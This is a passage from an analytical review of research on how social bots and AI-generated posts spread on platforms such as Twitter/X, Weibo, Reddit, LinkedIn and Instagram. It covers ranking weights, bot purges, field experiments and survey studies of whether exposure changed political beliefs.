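The researchers then counted retweets and compared the counts with those expected if the three labels were shuffled at random. Media accounts received far more retweets than chance would predict. Bots made more retweets than expected but did not receive significantly more. After adjusting for followers and activity, the researchers found that bots were slightly more central than ordinary people and much less central than media accounts. News outlets with many bots among their retweeters ranked higher on Twitter than on the web, but they also had more human retweeters, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers measured bots as a share of all retweeters.

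Most of these findings concern the average account. Because there were so few media accounts, they received only a small fraction of all retweets, and the bots as a group produced more messages and interacted with more people. The detector also labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots, against the 9 to 15% that Varol's team had estimated for Twitter as a whole. Bots may have been more common during the protests, but it is at least as likely that the detector mislabelled many excited people as bots, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were. Because the study used Twitter's version of the cascade, it did not credit bots for passing on other people's posts, which was most of what they did.

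The few accounts that do most of the sharing can also belong to ordinary people. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters from August to November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 59% were women and 64% were Republicans. They each posted about 2.8 such links a day. About 5% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and those followers got, on average, almost a quarter of the fake news available to them from supersharers.

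Researchers in an earlier study had suspected supersharers of using software to post. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues checked for automation with Botometer and manual review, and estimated an upper limit of 7.1% bots (confidence interval 2% to 12%). Supersharers' posting times and session lengths resembled those of other users, and they were no more likely to use apps that support automation. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, which suggests that most of them retweeted manually throughout the day.

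This alone doesn't show that bots were unimportant in 2020, though. The team built its panel by matching names and locations in voter records to Twitter accounts, which leaves out nearly every bot with an invented identity. The study shows that heavy sharing is weak evidence of automation, since a few thousand real voters can look much like a botnet in data on who posted what. It can't show how much those voters shared compared with bots.

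The largest dataset with labels for both bots and misinformation comes from the Chinese platform Weibo. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, gathered 11,393 posts that Weibo had judged to be misinformation and 16,416 real ones. On average, bots made up 29.3% of the accounts reposting a piece of misinformation and 31.1% of those reposting a real post. Among commenters, the figures were 10.9% and 14.7%. Vosoughi and colleagues, who studied a different platform with a different bot detector, also found that bots don't favour false stories.

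The comparison is hard to interpret because the team took about half of the real posts from Weibo's list of trending topics and the rest from verified news accounts. Bots seeking engagement would look for trending posts, so the real posts may have had more bots because they were already popular. A fairer comparison would match false and real posts on their early popularity.

The levels are also uncertain. Wan and colleagues paid people to label 100,000 random accounts, trained several detectors on the active ones, and combined the best four. The combined detector was right for 85% of the test accounts, but the labellers agreed with one another only moderately. If the detector misclassified bots and people at the same rate, the usual correction would turn 29.3% into about 20%, and 31.1% into 23%. Both percentages are averages over posts, so a post with ten reposts counts as much as one with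 ten thousand. Of all the active accounts that reposted, commented on or liked misinformation, the detector labelled 13.7% as bots, compared with 16.7% for real information.

### What deleting the bots leaves out

Each of these studies counts what bots did. Deleting the bots from the data does not show how far a story would have spread without them, because the remaining reshares are not the ones that would have happened if there had been no bots.

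Take a story with an R of 0.8, so that each human reshare leads to five in all, and let a hundred bots reshare it once each. If people respond to bots as they do to other people, every bot reshare prompts 0.8 human ones, and each of those leads to five. The bots add

100 × 0.8 × 5 = 400 human reshares

If people mostly ignore bots, or if few people follow them, a bot reshare might prompt only 0.1 human reshares. Then the bots add 100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50.

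Now suppose the data show 1,000 human reshares and the 100 from bots. Without the bots, the story would have had 600 human reshares in the first case and 950 in the second, but an analyst who deletes the bots' reshares is left with 1,000 in both. The deletion removes 9% of all reshares, although the bots caused 45% of them in the first case (500 of 1,100) and 14% in the second (150 of 1,100). The correct estimate depends on whether each bot reshare directly prompts an average of 0.8 or 0.1 human reshares, and the data don't show which.

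Also deleting the human reshares that came through the bots would overstate the bots' effect, because some of those people would have seen the story elsewhere. If half of the 400 would have reshared it anyway, the bots account for only 200 of those reshares. This overlap should be common for popular stories and rare for obscure ones.

Shao and colleagues ran a version of this analysis on a network of 227,363 accounts that had posted or retweeted links to low-credibility articles before the 2016 election. They disconnected accounts one by one, starting with those that had the highest bot scores, and counted the retweets and articles that disappeared. They concluded that removing a small percentage of likely bots could almost eliminate the spread of such links. This treats every lost retweet as one that nobody would otherwise have made. But because Twitter credits each retweet to the original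 poster, disconnecting a bot that had passed on someone else's tweet removed only the bot's own retweet and none of the ones it led to. The first error overstates the bots' effect and the second understates it, but nobody knows by how much. Removing the most influential accounts reduced the spread most, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots.

People retweeted likely bots almost as often as they retweeted other people, but whether this supports the figure of 0.8 for bots depends on how many of the likely bots were really bots. If 60% of the flagged accounts were people, who prompt 0.8 reshares each, and the other 40% were true bots prompting 0.1, the average for the flagged group would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If each human reshare then prompted 0.8 more, a hundred flagged reshares would appear to add 260 human ones in total, about five times what a hundred reshares by real bots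 would add.

Bots also share selectively. A bot that retweets whatever is trending will turn up in all the biggest cascades and almost none of the small ones, so the number of bots in a cascade will rise with the number of people even if no person responds to a bot. This could partly explain Shao and colleagues' evidence that human tweets rise with bot tweets.

A constant R is a simplification too. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) separates retweets caused by one user influencing another from those that occur because connected users already had similar interests. Liang argues that as a cascade gets deeper, influence weakens and similarity explains more. If so, a bot reshare near the start of a cascade could matter more than one at the end, and some of the deeper retweets that look like influence would have happened anyway.

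The order of events can help show whether bots lead or follow. *Social bots as agenda-builders*, by Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, examined the 2022 midterms in Ohio using 935,021 tweets posted from May to November by 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public, and 2,064 accounts that a detector called Tweetbotornot had labelled as bots. The researchers counted how often each group mentioned 17 issues and applied Granger tests, which check whether one group's past behaviour helps predict what another group does next, beyond what the second group's own past predicts.

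Bots led the campaigns on four issues, the press on one and the public on one. The public led the bots on eight. Bot activity predicted the tone of campaign tweets better than it predicted their subjects, particularly when the tone was negative. In *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*, a summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, the researchers describe the bots' impact as moderate.

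With 17 issues and the usual 5% threshold, a Granger test would find about one "leading" relationship by chance, so the one issue on which bots led the press and the one on which they led the public are probably noise. Bots led the campaigns on four issues, which is less likely to be noise, but a common cause could still produce the pattern. If a candidate says something inflammatory at a debate, automated accounts may tweet about it within seconds and the campaign's staff the next morning, and the bots will seem to have led the campaign. The stronger result is that bots followed the public more than the public followed them, which fits the idea that these accounts pick up whatever people are already discussing.

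Another approach is to construct a comparison for each story. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* does this for posts on X that received a helpful note. It matches each post with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other posts chosen to resemble it, and compares how their reposts grew afterwards. The same method could be used for bots by comparing each story that bots joined with a weighted average of stories that had been growing equally fast without them. The comparison would still fail if bots are good at spotting which of two equally fast-growing stories is about to spread faster.

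### Purges as natural experiments

When a platform deletes many bots at once for reasons unrelated to any one story, researchers can compare stories that had depended on the deleted accounts with stories that had not. Suppose a group of websites heavily promoted by bots got 1,000 tweets a day from ordinary users before a purge and 800 afterwards, while websites without bot support went from 1,000 to 950. The first group lost 20% and the second 5%, so a reasonable estimate is that the bots had been prompting about 15% of ordinary users' tweets about the first group. Both counts must exclude the deleted accounts' own tweets, because the purge removes those by definition.

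The estimate is good only if nothing else affected the two groups differently in those days. Platforms often purge accounts during a crisis or while changing their ranking algorithm and rules, and public attention may shift to other news. The deleted accounts are also only those the platform could catch, which may be the crudest and least influential. Operators can replace them within days, so a comparison over a long period may also include the replacements' effect.

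Twitter's purge of July 2018 is the best-known opportunity of this kind. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* describes how Silva and Proksch used it to measure how many followers politicians in the European Union lost when Twitter deleted the accounts. They found that the radical right lost the most. This is good evidence of who had the most suspicious followers, but only indirect evidence of amplification, since a bot can follow a politician without resharing anything, and a fall in followers doesn't show that fewer people saw the politician's posts. To measure amplification, a researcher would have to track the remaining users' reshares, as in the example above.

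Purges also provide no evidence about heavy sharers who aren't automated. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues think many of the supersharers in their study may have survived Twitter's purges because they retweeted by hand.

### Planting messages with bots

The most direct method is for researchers to run the bots themselves, choosing the message, the accounts that post it and the time, so the bots can't be following a trend. In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (2017), Mønsted and colleagues built 39 Twitter bots, let them gather followers, and had them coordinate to promote selected hashtags.

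They compared two models of how repeated exposure works. In simple contagion, each exposure gives a person the same independent chance of adopting a hashtag, whoever it comes from. In complex contagion, the chance depends on how many different accounts the person has seen using it. The complex model fitted the data better. If this holds more generally, the 0.8 or 0.1 in the example above isn't a fixed property of a bot. A hundred bots whose followers overlap could prompt more reshares than a hundred bots with separate audiences, because each follower would see the message from several apparently independent sources.

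The experiment shows that bots can introduce hashtags that people pick up, but not how often this happens in practice. Most of the people who saw the hashtags had chosen to follow the bots, and the messages were harmless, as they should be in an experiment on people who haven't agreed to take part. False political stories may spread more easily or meet more resistance.

Such experiments are also hard to make large enough. In Vosoughi and colleagues' data, about two-thirds of the cascades had no retweets, while a few had tens of thousands. If a researcher planted 200 stories and had bots promote a random half, one story that happened to spread widely could determine which half did better on average. The researcher would need either thousands of stories or an outcome that varies less to get a reliable answer.

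### The Reddit award experiment

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) measured an easier outcome, the activity of individual users, in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit*. Between April 2025 and January 2026 they gave awards to people who had recently posted or commented on one of 12 general-interest forums. A Reddit award is a badge that anyone can see under the post. The one they gave cost a dollar and came with a private message of up to 100 characters.

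The researchers randomly assigned 2,442 cases to nine conditions, with 263 to 275 cases in each. One group got nothing. The others got an award from an account that looked human, which opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger", or from one that opened with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each award came with one of four reasons: the recipient's clear logic, their empathy, their moral integrity, or a lottery win. The researchers operated both types of account, so any difference between them came from whether the account presented itself as a human or a bot.

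The researchers compared each user's activity in the 12 hours after the award with that user's activity in the week before. None of the eight kinds of award increased the number of contributions or words compared with the control group. Users who won a bot's lottery made fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (p = 0.009), where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the award had no effect. Their tone also became slightly less positive. Users were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparent human than to the bot.

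The experiment also tested whether the award would lead other users to respond more to the recipient. The only sign of this was that users whose morals were praised by apparent humans received more votes on their later posts than the control group did (p = 0.048).

Oda and colleagues planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected values because the results were mostly null. If they had corrected for only the eight comparisons with the control group, the strongest result would have needed a p-value below about 0.006. The smallest p-value for the amount that users wrote was 0.009, so the lottery's backfire may be a chance finding. The researchers also say that the effect of moral praise disappears under a stricter test.

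The lack of any increase is more informative, with some limits. Activity on Reddit varies a lot from day to day, and the researchers accept that nine conditions may have left too few cases in each to detect a small effect. An earlier Reddit experiment, which used anonymous awards and had a sample three times as large for only two conditions, did find that awards made people post more. Reddit has changed its award system since then. Halfway through the new experiment, it also changed how it notifies recipients, and the team doesn't know how many of them noticed the award.

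The experiment tested whether one small stimulus, an award from an openly labelled bot, makes a person more active, and the effect was close to zero. A bot that hides what it is and passes on a rumour people want to share is a different stimulus. Awards from accounts that appeared human are a closer match, because software-run accounts in deceptive networks also pose as people, and these awards did not raise activity either. But the experiment did not ask anyone to pass anything on, so it did not measure how many reshares a bot's reshare prompts.

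## Testing whether feeds favour AI-generated posts

Bots can widen a story's reach without any human resharing it from them, if their likes and reposts lead the ranking algorithm to show it to more people. The algorithm may also favour AI-generated posts, whoever publishes them. A feed ranked by predicted reactions will show more AI-generated posts than a chronological one whenever those posts attract more reactions, even if its code doesn't refer to AI. A stronger claim is that the feed ranks an AI-generated post above a human-made one that people would react to equally. Most studies cited for either claim count reactions, which depend on both the algorithm and the audience.

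### How false engagement becomes real views

Suppose the weights in a feed's ranking score are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 20 for a reshare, and the model expects a 5% chance of a like, 0.2% of a reply and 0.5% of a reshare:

score = 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.002 + 20 × 0.005 = 0.17

Now suppose bots reshare the post until the model's predicted chance of a reshare reaches 1%. The last term doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and the score rises to 0.27.

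A 59% higher score can bring far more than 59% extra views, because a post has to outscore others to appear in a feed. Suppose 10,000 people might see this post, and the score it needs to get into their feeds is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5. A score of 0.17 gets it into 17.5% of the feeds, or 1,750. A score of 0.27 gets it into 42.5%, or 4,250. If the 2,500 additional viewers, who are real people, like the post, their reactions may keep its score up after the bots stop. If they ignore it, the predictions should fall again.

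The hard part for a bot operator is raising the predicted chance that users will engage with a post. A thousand fake likes add nothing directly to the post's score, because the weights apply to predicted chances and not to counts. The likes help only if they change the model's predictions or which posts it considers, and both are plausible. Twitter's 2023 model used several thousand features, including the history of engagement, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). X also finds posts by strangers by modelling users' interests and interactions, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), so likes from bots that behave like gun owners might bring a post to real gun owners. Outsiders don't know how many fake reactions it takes to double a predicted chance.

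The weights a feed gives to different reactions determine which ones are most useful to fake. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The post in the example would have scored 0.057 under those weights. Doubling its chance of a repost would have raised the score by only 9%, while doubling its chance of a reply would have raised it by 47%.

### What X has published about its weights

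The weights appeared to be missing from an earlier release of X's code, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X added the working values on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like") (Antipov, 2026). *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the same release let users check whether X had restricted their posts.

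The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer read the code with the help of AI, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for reporting the post. These weights multiply the predicted chance of each action, not the number of times it has happened, so people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Fake likes don't add up for the same reason. Reports are rare, so a typical predicted chance of one might be 0.01%, which takes 0.023 off the score, about as much as a 5% chance of a like adds.

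Time spent looking at a post also counts, at 0.004 per predicted second. Going by the coefficients alone, six seconds of viewing is worth about as much as a 5% chance of a like, although the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the apparent lack of such a term in Twitter's formula, reasoning that people linger over trashy content they would never repost. If bizarre AI images hold people's attention, the term gives those images an advantage that like counts would not show.

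Under its published rules, X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the user does follow. When one author has several posts in the same ranking, they keep 100%, 62.5%, 43.75% and about 34% of their scores in turn, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow also have to pass 26 more visibility checks than posts from followed accounts, and X sets the spam classifier for them to catch more spam, even if that means more false alarms.

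None of these is a numerical discount for accounts that X suspects of being bots. X seems to handle suspect accounts with labels and filters, which can remove a post from recommendations altogether. By December 2026 the labels included "llm slop" and "fast reply spam" for replies, each lasting 30 days, according to *X AI Algorithm Update*, an AI-assisted reading of the latest code by one user, Mick. X had also written a rule to show only one copy when several accounts post the same image, but had not switched it on. That rule would probably do little against a network with an image generator, which can give every account a slightly different picture.

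X's rule for helping newcomers may also help fake accounts. It occasionally moves a post by a small account up to around sixteenth place in a stranger's feed. In August this applied to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. According to Mick, the limit was 50,000 by December, and early likes help determine which new post is moved up. If so, a few dozen bot likes on a small account's new post could matter more than thousands on a post that is already popular.

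Published code has limits as evidence. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the finished feed to the components that produce it. They found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder after X built its language model, Grok, into them. The August 2026 release filled in many of the numbers, but X still withholds the instructions it gives its classifiers. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital cites a comment in the code explaining that X does this to make the system harder to game. Outsiders can therefore see that an "llm slop" label exists, but they can't test what triggers it. They also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

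### Three studies with different answers

Reading a feed's code can't settle whether AI-generated posts do better than other posts, so researchers have compared how the two perform. Their findings differ, in large part because the studies make different comparisons.

Drolsbach and colleagues used Community Notes to identify AI-generated misinformation on X and found that it got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than other misleading posts. The advantage shrank to 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes after they adjusted for the post's topic, tone, believability and media type, the author's follower count, account age and verification, and the month.

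Reactions and views rose by similar amounts, so AI-generated posts got only about 3% more reposts and 6% more likes per view. A feed that pushed AI images on users regardless of their response would tend to lower reactions per view. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that people react a little more to these posts and the algorithm therefore shows them to more people. They don't prove it, because from the moment a post appears, views lead to reactions and reactions lead to more views.

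The 82,076 posts in the data had more than 168 billion views, an average of over 2 million each. They had already become widely visible, and selecting such posts can create an apparent difference in reach where none exists. Suppose that AI-generated and other false posts spread equally well, and that out of 1,000 of each, 900 get 1,000 views and 100 get 100,000. Note writers catch all the popular posts, but only 5% of the obscure AI-generated ones and 10% of the other obscure ones. The flagged AI-generated posts then average about 69,000 views and the others 53,000, a 30% difference that comes entirely from which posts got notes. If obvious AI fakes attract notes sooner than other falsehoods do, AI-generated posts would instead seem to spread less than they really do. Notes also slow a post's spread once they appear, so a difference in how quickly they arrive would affect the comparison.

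More views do not necessarily mean that more people were deceived. Drolsbach and colleagues used a model to describe the posts, and it rated 77% of the AI-generated ones as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others. The AI-generated posts were also nearly twice as likely to be entertainment. The researchers' prompt described every post as misleading, which may have lowered the ratings, but it did so for both groups. Some of the extra views probably came from people who enjoyed posts that were obviously fake.

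Wu and colleagues compared LinkedIn posts by the same author, using 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. A post that scored 0.1 higher for AI writing than its author's other posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments, or about one more for the median post, which had 76. A post that scored 1 instead of 0 would get about 16% more, but the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.13, so an author's posts rarely differ that much.

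Post length accounted for 60% of the association between AI scores and engagement, and links accounted for 34%. Posts with higher AI scores were longer, and doubling a post's length was associated with 24% more engagement. They were also less likely to contain a link, and links were associated with 17% less engagement. Explicit requests to comment, share or follow accounted for about 5% of the association, and all ten measured features together accounted for 92%.

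Whether to control for post length depends on the question. An author deciding whether to use AI should include the effect of length, since a model that makes long posts easier to write does bring the author more reactions. A researcher testing whether readers or the algorithm respond to AI writing itself should control for length, after which almost no effect of AI remains. The effect of links is also ambiguous. Readers may react less to a post that sends them elsewhere, or LinkedIn may show it to fewer people, and the data don't include the view counts needed to distinguish these explanations.

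The team also followed authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history gained 5.6% in engagement per post, and those whose scores fell by as much lost 6.4%. A real effect would produce this symmetry, but so would people using AI more in months when they worked harder on their LinkedIn presence. Wu and colleagues don't claim to have excluded such explanations.

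The third study, *The Meme Is the Message* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers the 2024 US presidential election, using 239,526 Instagram images posted between April and August. The researchers ran an OpenAI detector on each image and asked a language model whether it was a meme. After adjusting for the account's follower count, they found that memes got 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations more likes and comments than other images, while AI-generated images got fewer.

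AI generation and the meme format had a positive interaction, meaning that AI generation lowered engagement less for memes than for other images. Suppose that AI generation lowers engagement by 0.2 standard deviations, the meme format raises it by 0.3, and combining them adds another 0.1. An AI-generated meme then ends up at −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, above an ordinary AI image at −0.2 but below a human-made meme at 0.3. Whether AI-generated memes get more engagement than human-made ones depends on the sizes of these effects. Chang and colleagues describe the boost from the interaction as slight, and their paper is inconsistent about whether it is stronger for likes or for comments.

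| | X | LinkedIn | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Drolsbach and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
| AI-generated posts compared with | Other misleading posts that received notes | The same author's other posts | Other election images, allowing for followers |
| Result | 12% more views, 16% more reposts | 1.5% more reactions and comments per 0.1 of AI score | Fewer likes and comments, with a smaller loss for memes |
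| Views analysed | Yes | No | No |

### Why the answers differ

Differences between authors can reverse a result. For example, a well-known author might publish nine human-written posts with 100 reactions each and one AI-generated post with 110, while an obscure author publishes one human-written post with 20 reactions and nine AI-generated posts with 22 each. Each author gets 10% more reactions on AI-generated posts. Yet the ten human-written posts average 92 reactions and the ten AI-generated posts average about 31, so someone who pooled all the posts would conclude that AI cuts engagement by about two-thirds.

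The LinkedIn data follow a similar pattern. When Wu and colleagues compared posts across authors, allowing for length, tone, topic, links, timing and followers, a score of 1 was associated with about 23% less engagement than a score of 0. Comparing each author's own posts gave the 16% gain when they didn't allow for length or links, and almost no difference when they did. The Instagram study allows for followers but doesn't compare posts from the same account, so its negative result might partly reflect who used image generators in 2024. The study of X has the same weakness, though it controls for more factors.

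The studies also cover different platforms and formats. The Instagram study covers still pictures from a period when many AI images were easy to recognise, the LinkedIn study covers texts of at least 50 words, and the study of X covers mostly pictures and videos that fooled or amused enough people that someone wrote a note. Disclosure could matter too. Wu and colleagues cite research on TikTok in which AI labels reduced engagement, whereas few LinkedIn authors tell readers that they used a model.

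Finally, every detector makes mistakes, and random mistakes pull an estimated difference towards zero. Where any of these studies reports little or no effect, the true effect could therefore be larger.

### Separating the algorithm from the audience

A post's reaction count depends on both how many people the algorithm showed it to and how many of them responded. To isolate the algorithm's effect, a researcher has to hold the audience's behaviour fixed or change the ranking itself.

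Test accounts let a researcher control behaviour. A researcher could open 200 accounts in pairs, have both accounts in each pair follow the same people and log in at the same times, and program one to linger on AI images and the other on photographs. Any systematic difference between their later feeds comes from that behaviour. Stanusch and colleagues audited searches to avoid the influence of past activity, whereas paired accounts let the researcher control it. The test needs many pairs because the feeds of two identical accounts can differ by chance.

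On platforms that offer both a ranked and a chronological feed, researchers can also compare the two for the same account. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 synthetic accounts that read X's "For You" and "Following" feeds during the 2024 US election. Toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts were all more common in the ranked feed. For left-leaning accounts, the algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80%, which would raise a share of 5% in the chronological feed to 9% in the ranked one. For right-leaning accounts, the share of toxic posts did not change significantly. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts whatever the account's politics, so personal taste doesn't explain that result.

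The audit sorted posts by tone and politics, but the same design would work for AI-generated posts, with two complications. First, the "Following" feed contains only accounts the user follows, while "For You" adds strangers, so a difference between the feeds could come from the wider pool of accounts rather than the ranking. Comparing only posts from followed accounts in both feeds would avoid this problem. Second, the detector would make errors. Suppose AI-generated posts are 5% of the chronological feed and 10% of the ranked one, and the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It would flag 8.75% of posts in the chronological feed and 12.5% in the ranked one, so an actual amplification of 100% would be measured as 43%.

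Synthetic accounts react as their programmers expect people to, whereas a 2025 audit of the same platform by Milli and colleagues used real users. It compared the posts that the engagement-based ranking selected for each person with a chronological baseline. According to Li and Gao's summary, the ranking amplified divisive content that users say they do not want. Asking people what they want is especially useful for AI-generated posts, since someone may stare at a strange picture for ten seconds and still wish the feed had left it out. Milli's audit was not designed to measure AI content, so we can't assume its result applies to such posts.

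Experiments on live feeds go further because they change what people see. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This measures the effect of the whole ranking system, including its effect on how long people stay, but can't show which part of the system favours a given kind of post. For a narrower test, a platform could remove one factor, such as viewing time, from the ranking for a random 1% of users, then compare the share of their views that goes to AI-generated posts with the share among other users.

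X already has at least some of the code needed for experiments of this kind. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, its published code assigns each pairing of post and viewer to one of 100 fixed groups and can withhold posts from a chosen percentage of those groups. The default is zero. If X withheld each AI-generated post from a random tenth of the people due to see it, researchers could measure how many of those people came across it anyway and how many reshares the recommendation had caused.

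Researchers without a platform's help can publish matched posts, for example the same true statement with a photograph or with an AI-generated picture, and count views. Views depend partly on how users react, so this tests the feed and its users together. If the logarithm of views has a standard deviation of 2, a reasonable guess for a quantity that ranges from dozens to millions, researchers need about 4,700 posts of each kind for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference. That many posts from one team would look like a spam campaign to the platform.

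Simulation is the remaining option. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, calibrated it on posts about the 2024 election, and changed one component at a time. They studied posts linking to low-credibility websites, which need not involve AI. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 33% of reactions to low-credibility posts and 46% of reactions to high-credibility ones. The ranking score is a weighted sum of expected reactions, so likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights barely narrowed the exposure gap between the two kinds of post, and sometimes widened it. Cutting the score of any post with too few expected replies and quotes did narrow the gap, with no loss of engagement.

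The simulation can isolate a component because the researchers control everything in it, but its results depend on how accurately they copied the ranking model and on their assumptions about how people respond. The proposed rule also treats replies as evidence of thought. Language models can now write replies easily, and X has just built labels for AI-written ones, so a bot network might learn to satisfy the rule by replying to its own posts.

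### What the posts earn

People who run AI-content accounts care about total income, and an account can earn a lot even if its posts do no better than anyone else's. Suppose a platform pays $0.50 per 1,000 views. A video that costs 10 cents to generate breaks even at 200 views, and one that costs $50 to film breaks even at 100,000. If one post in 1,000 reaches a million views and the rest get almost none, 1,000 generated videos cost $100 and bring in about $500. Filming 1,000 videos would cost $50,000.

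Stanusch and colleagues adopt 404 Media's description of this strategy as a "brute force" attack on the algorithm, in which producers publish many low-effort posts until one spreads. The strategy also makes lists of viral posts poor evidence that feeds favour AI, so a fair test compares views per post. If AI accounts publish ten times as many videos as other accounts, and every video has the same chance of going viral, ten out of eleven viral videos will be AI-generated on average.

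In 2024, DiResta and Goldstein described spammers and scammers on Facebook who were building audiences with AI-generated images and seemed to want money or followers rather than political influence. The feed sometimes recommended the unlabelled images to people who didn't follow the pages, but this doesn't show that they reached those people more easily than photographs posted by equally determined spammers.

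False engagement can also occur here, because a bot's video views may earn its owner money directly. According to Stanusch and colleagues, four of the ten leading YouTube channels by subscribers in May 2025 used AI-generated material in every video, though some showed signs of artificially inflated growth. The ranking was presumably by new subscribers that month, since the channels with the most subscribers overall are long established. On Deezer, where payment also depends on plays, most streams of AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent.

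Platforms have since changed their payment rules and their ranking. YouTube updated its guidelines on 15 July 2025 to better identify mass-produced and repetitive videos, a change that doesn't target individual AI-made videos. LinkedIn gave users a way to report AI slop in 2026. On X, the weight for a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 by December, according to Mick. X also introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Posts labelled for reply-fishing are supposed to get no ranking credit for predicted replies, but one switch is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalty is in force.

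Researchers could use those dates as a test. If AI-generated posts draw more "not interested" clicks than others, their views should fall relative to those of other posts each time X increases the penalty. But each increase was small, and the December release alone changed 211 files, so a fall in views could have many causes.

Payment rules and ranking rules should also have different effects. When a platform stops paying for mass-produced videos, producers have less reason to upload, so uploads should fall while views per remaining video stay about the same. When it ranks such videos lower, views per video should fall first. LinkedIn announced that views of AI slop had dropped 40%, but researchers would need the number of slop posts before and after the change to tell whether the drop came from fewer posts or fewer views per post.

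## Estimating what exposure does to belief

Even an exact count of the extra people a campaign reached would not show how much the posts changed their beliefs. Researchers outside the platforms have mostly studied this by surveying the same people before and after a campaign and linking their answers to their social media accounts. Platforms can also change the feeds of randomly chosen users. Most of the large studies of both kinds found no measurable effect on political attitudes. Each of these results is evidence only against effects large enough for that study to detect.

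### Surveys linked to Twitter accounts

The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans, was an obvious test case because Twitter had identified its accounts. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) used a survey in which 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week answered the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers the identifiers of 4,256 agency accounts, so they could find out who had come into contact with one between the two surveys. Contact could mean liking or retweeting an agency tweet, following an agency account, or following somebody who mentioned one.

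Contact with the agency had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes measured, including how warmly people rated the opposing party, where they stood on political issues, and how one-sided the accounts they followed were.

About 19% of the participants had been in contact with the agency, but for many of them this happened before the first survey, so their earlier views were unknown. That left 44 people to compare with 1,106 who had no contact. With groups of that size and no statistical adjustment, a study has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary within a group). That would be a very large effect for a few tweets.

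A second analysis extended the period to February 2016 through April 2018, which raised the number of people who had contact with the agency's accounts to 213 and lowered the smallest detectable difference to about 0.21 standard deviations. It also detected no effect, but its only outcome was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and few people change position on that scale in two years. Bail and colleagues say they could not determine whether the agency influenced the 2016 election. By the time of their main survey, Twitter had already suspended many of the accounts, and the number active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100.

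*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses data from the 2016 US election. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers listed the accounts each person followed, collected the 1.2 billion posts those accounts published over eight months, and identified those from Russian accounts.

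About 63% of Twitter users had at least one Russian post in their timeline, which would be about 32 million Americans. Few followed the agency, and by election day 75 to 80% of the exposure to foreign campaigns came from retweets by ordinary accounts. In the last month, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median was zero, because a tenth of the participants accounted for 98% of the exposure. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did.

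Participants had placed themselves, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton on scales for eight issues and for general ideology. Exposure to Russian posts was not associated with moving towards Trump's positions or seeing the candidates as further apart. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

A significance test can miss a real effect when the study is small, so the team also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect larger than a chosen limit. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 0-to-100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, that limit is six points. The study therefore rules out large shifts in opinion on those outcomes, but it could have missed a shift of two or three points among exposed users.

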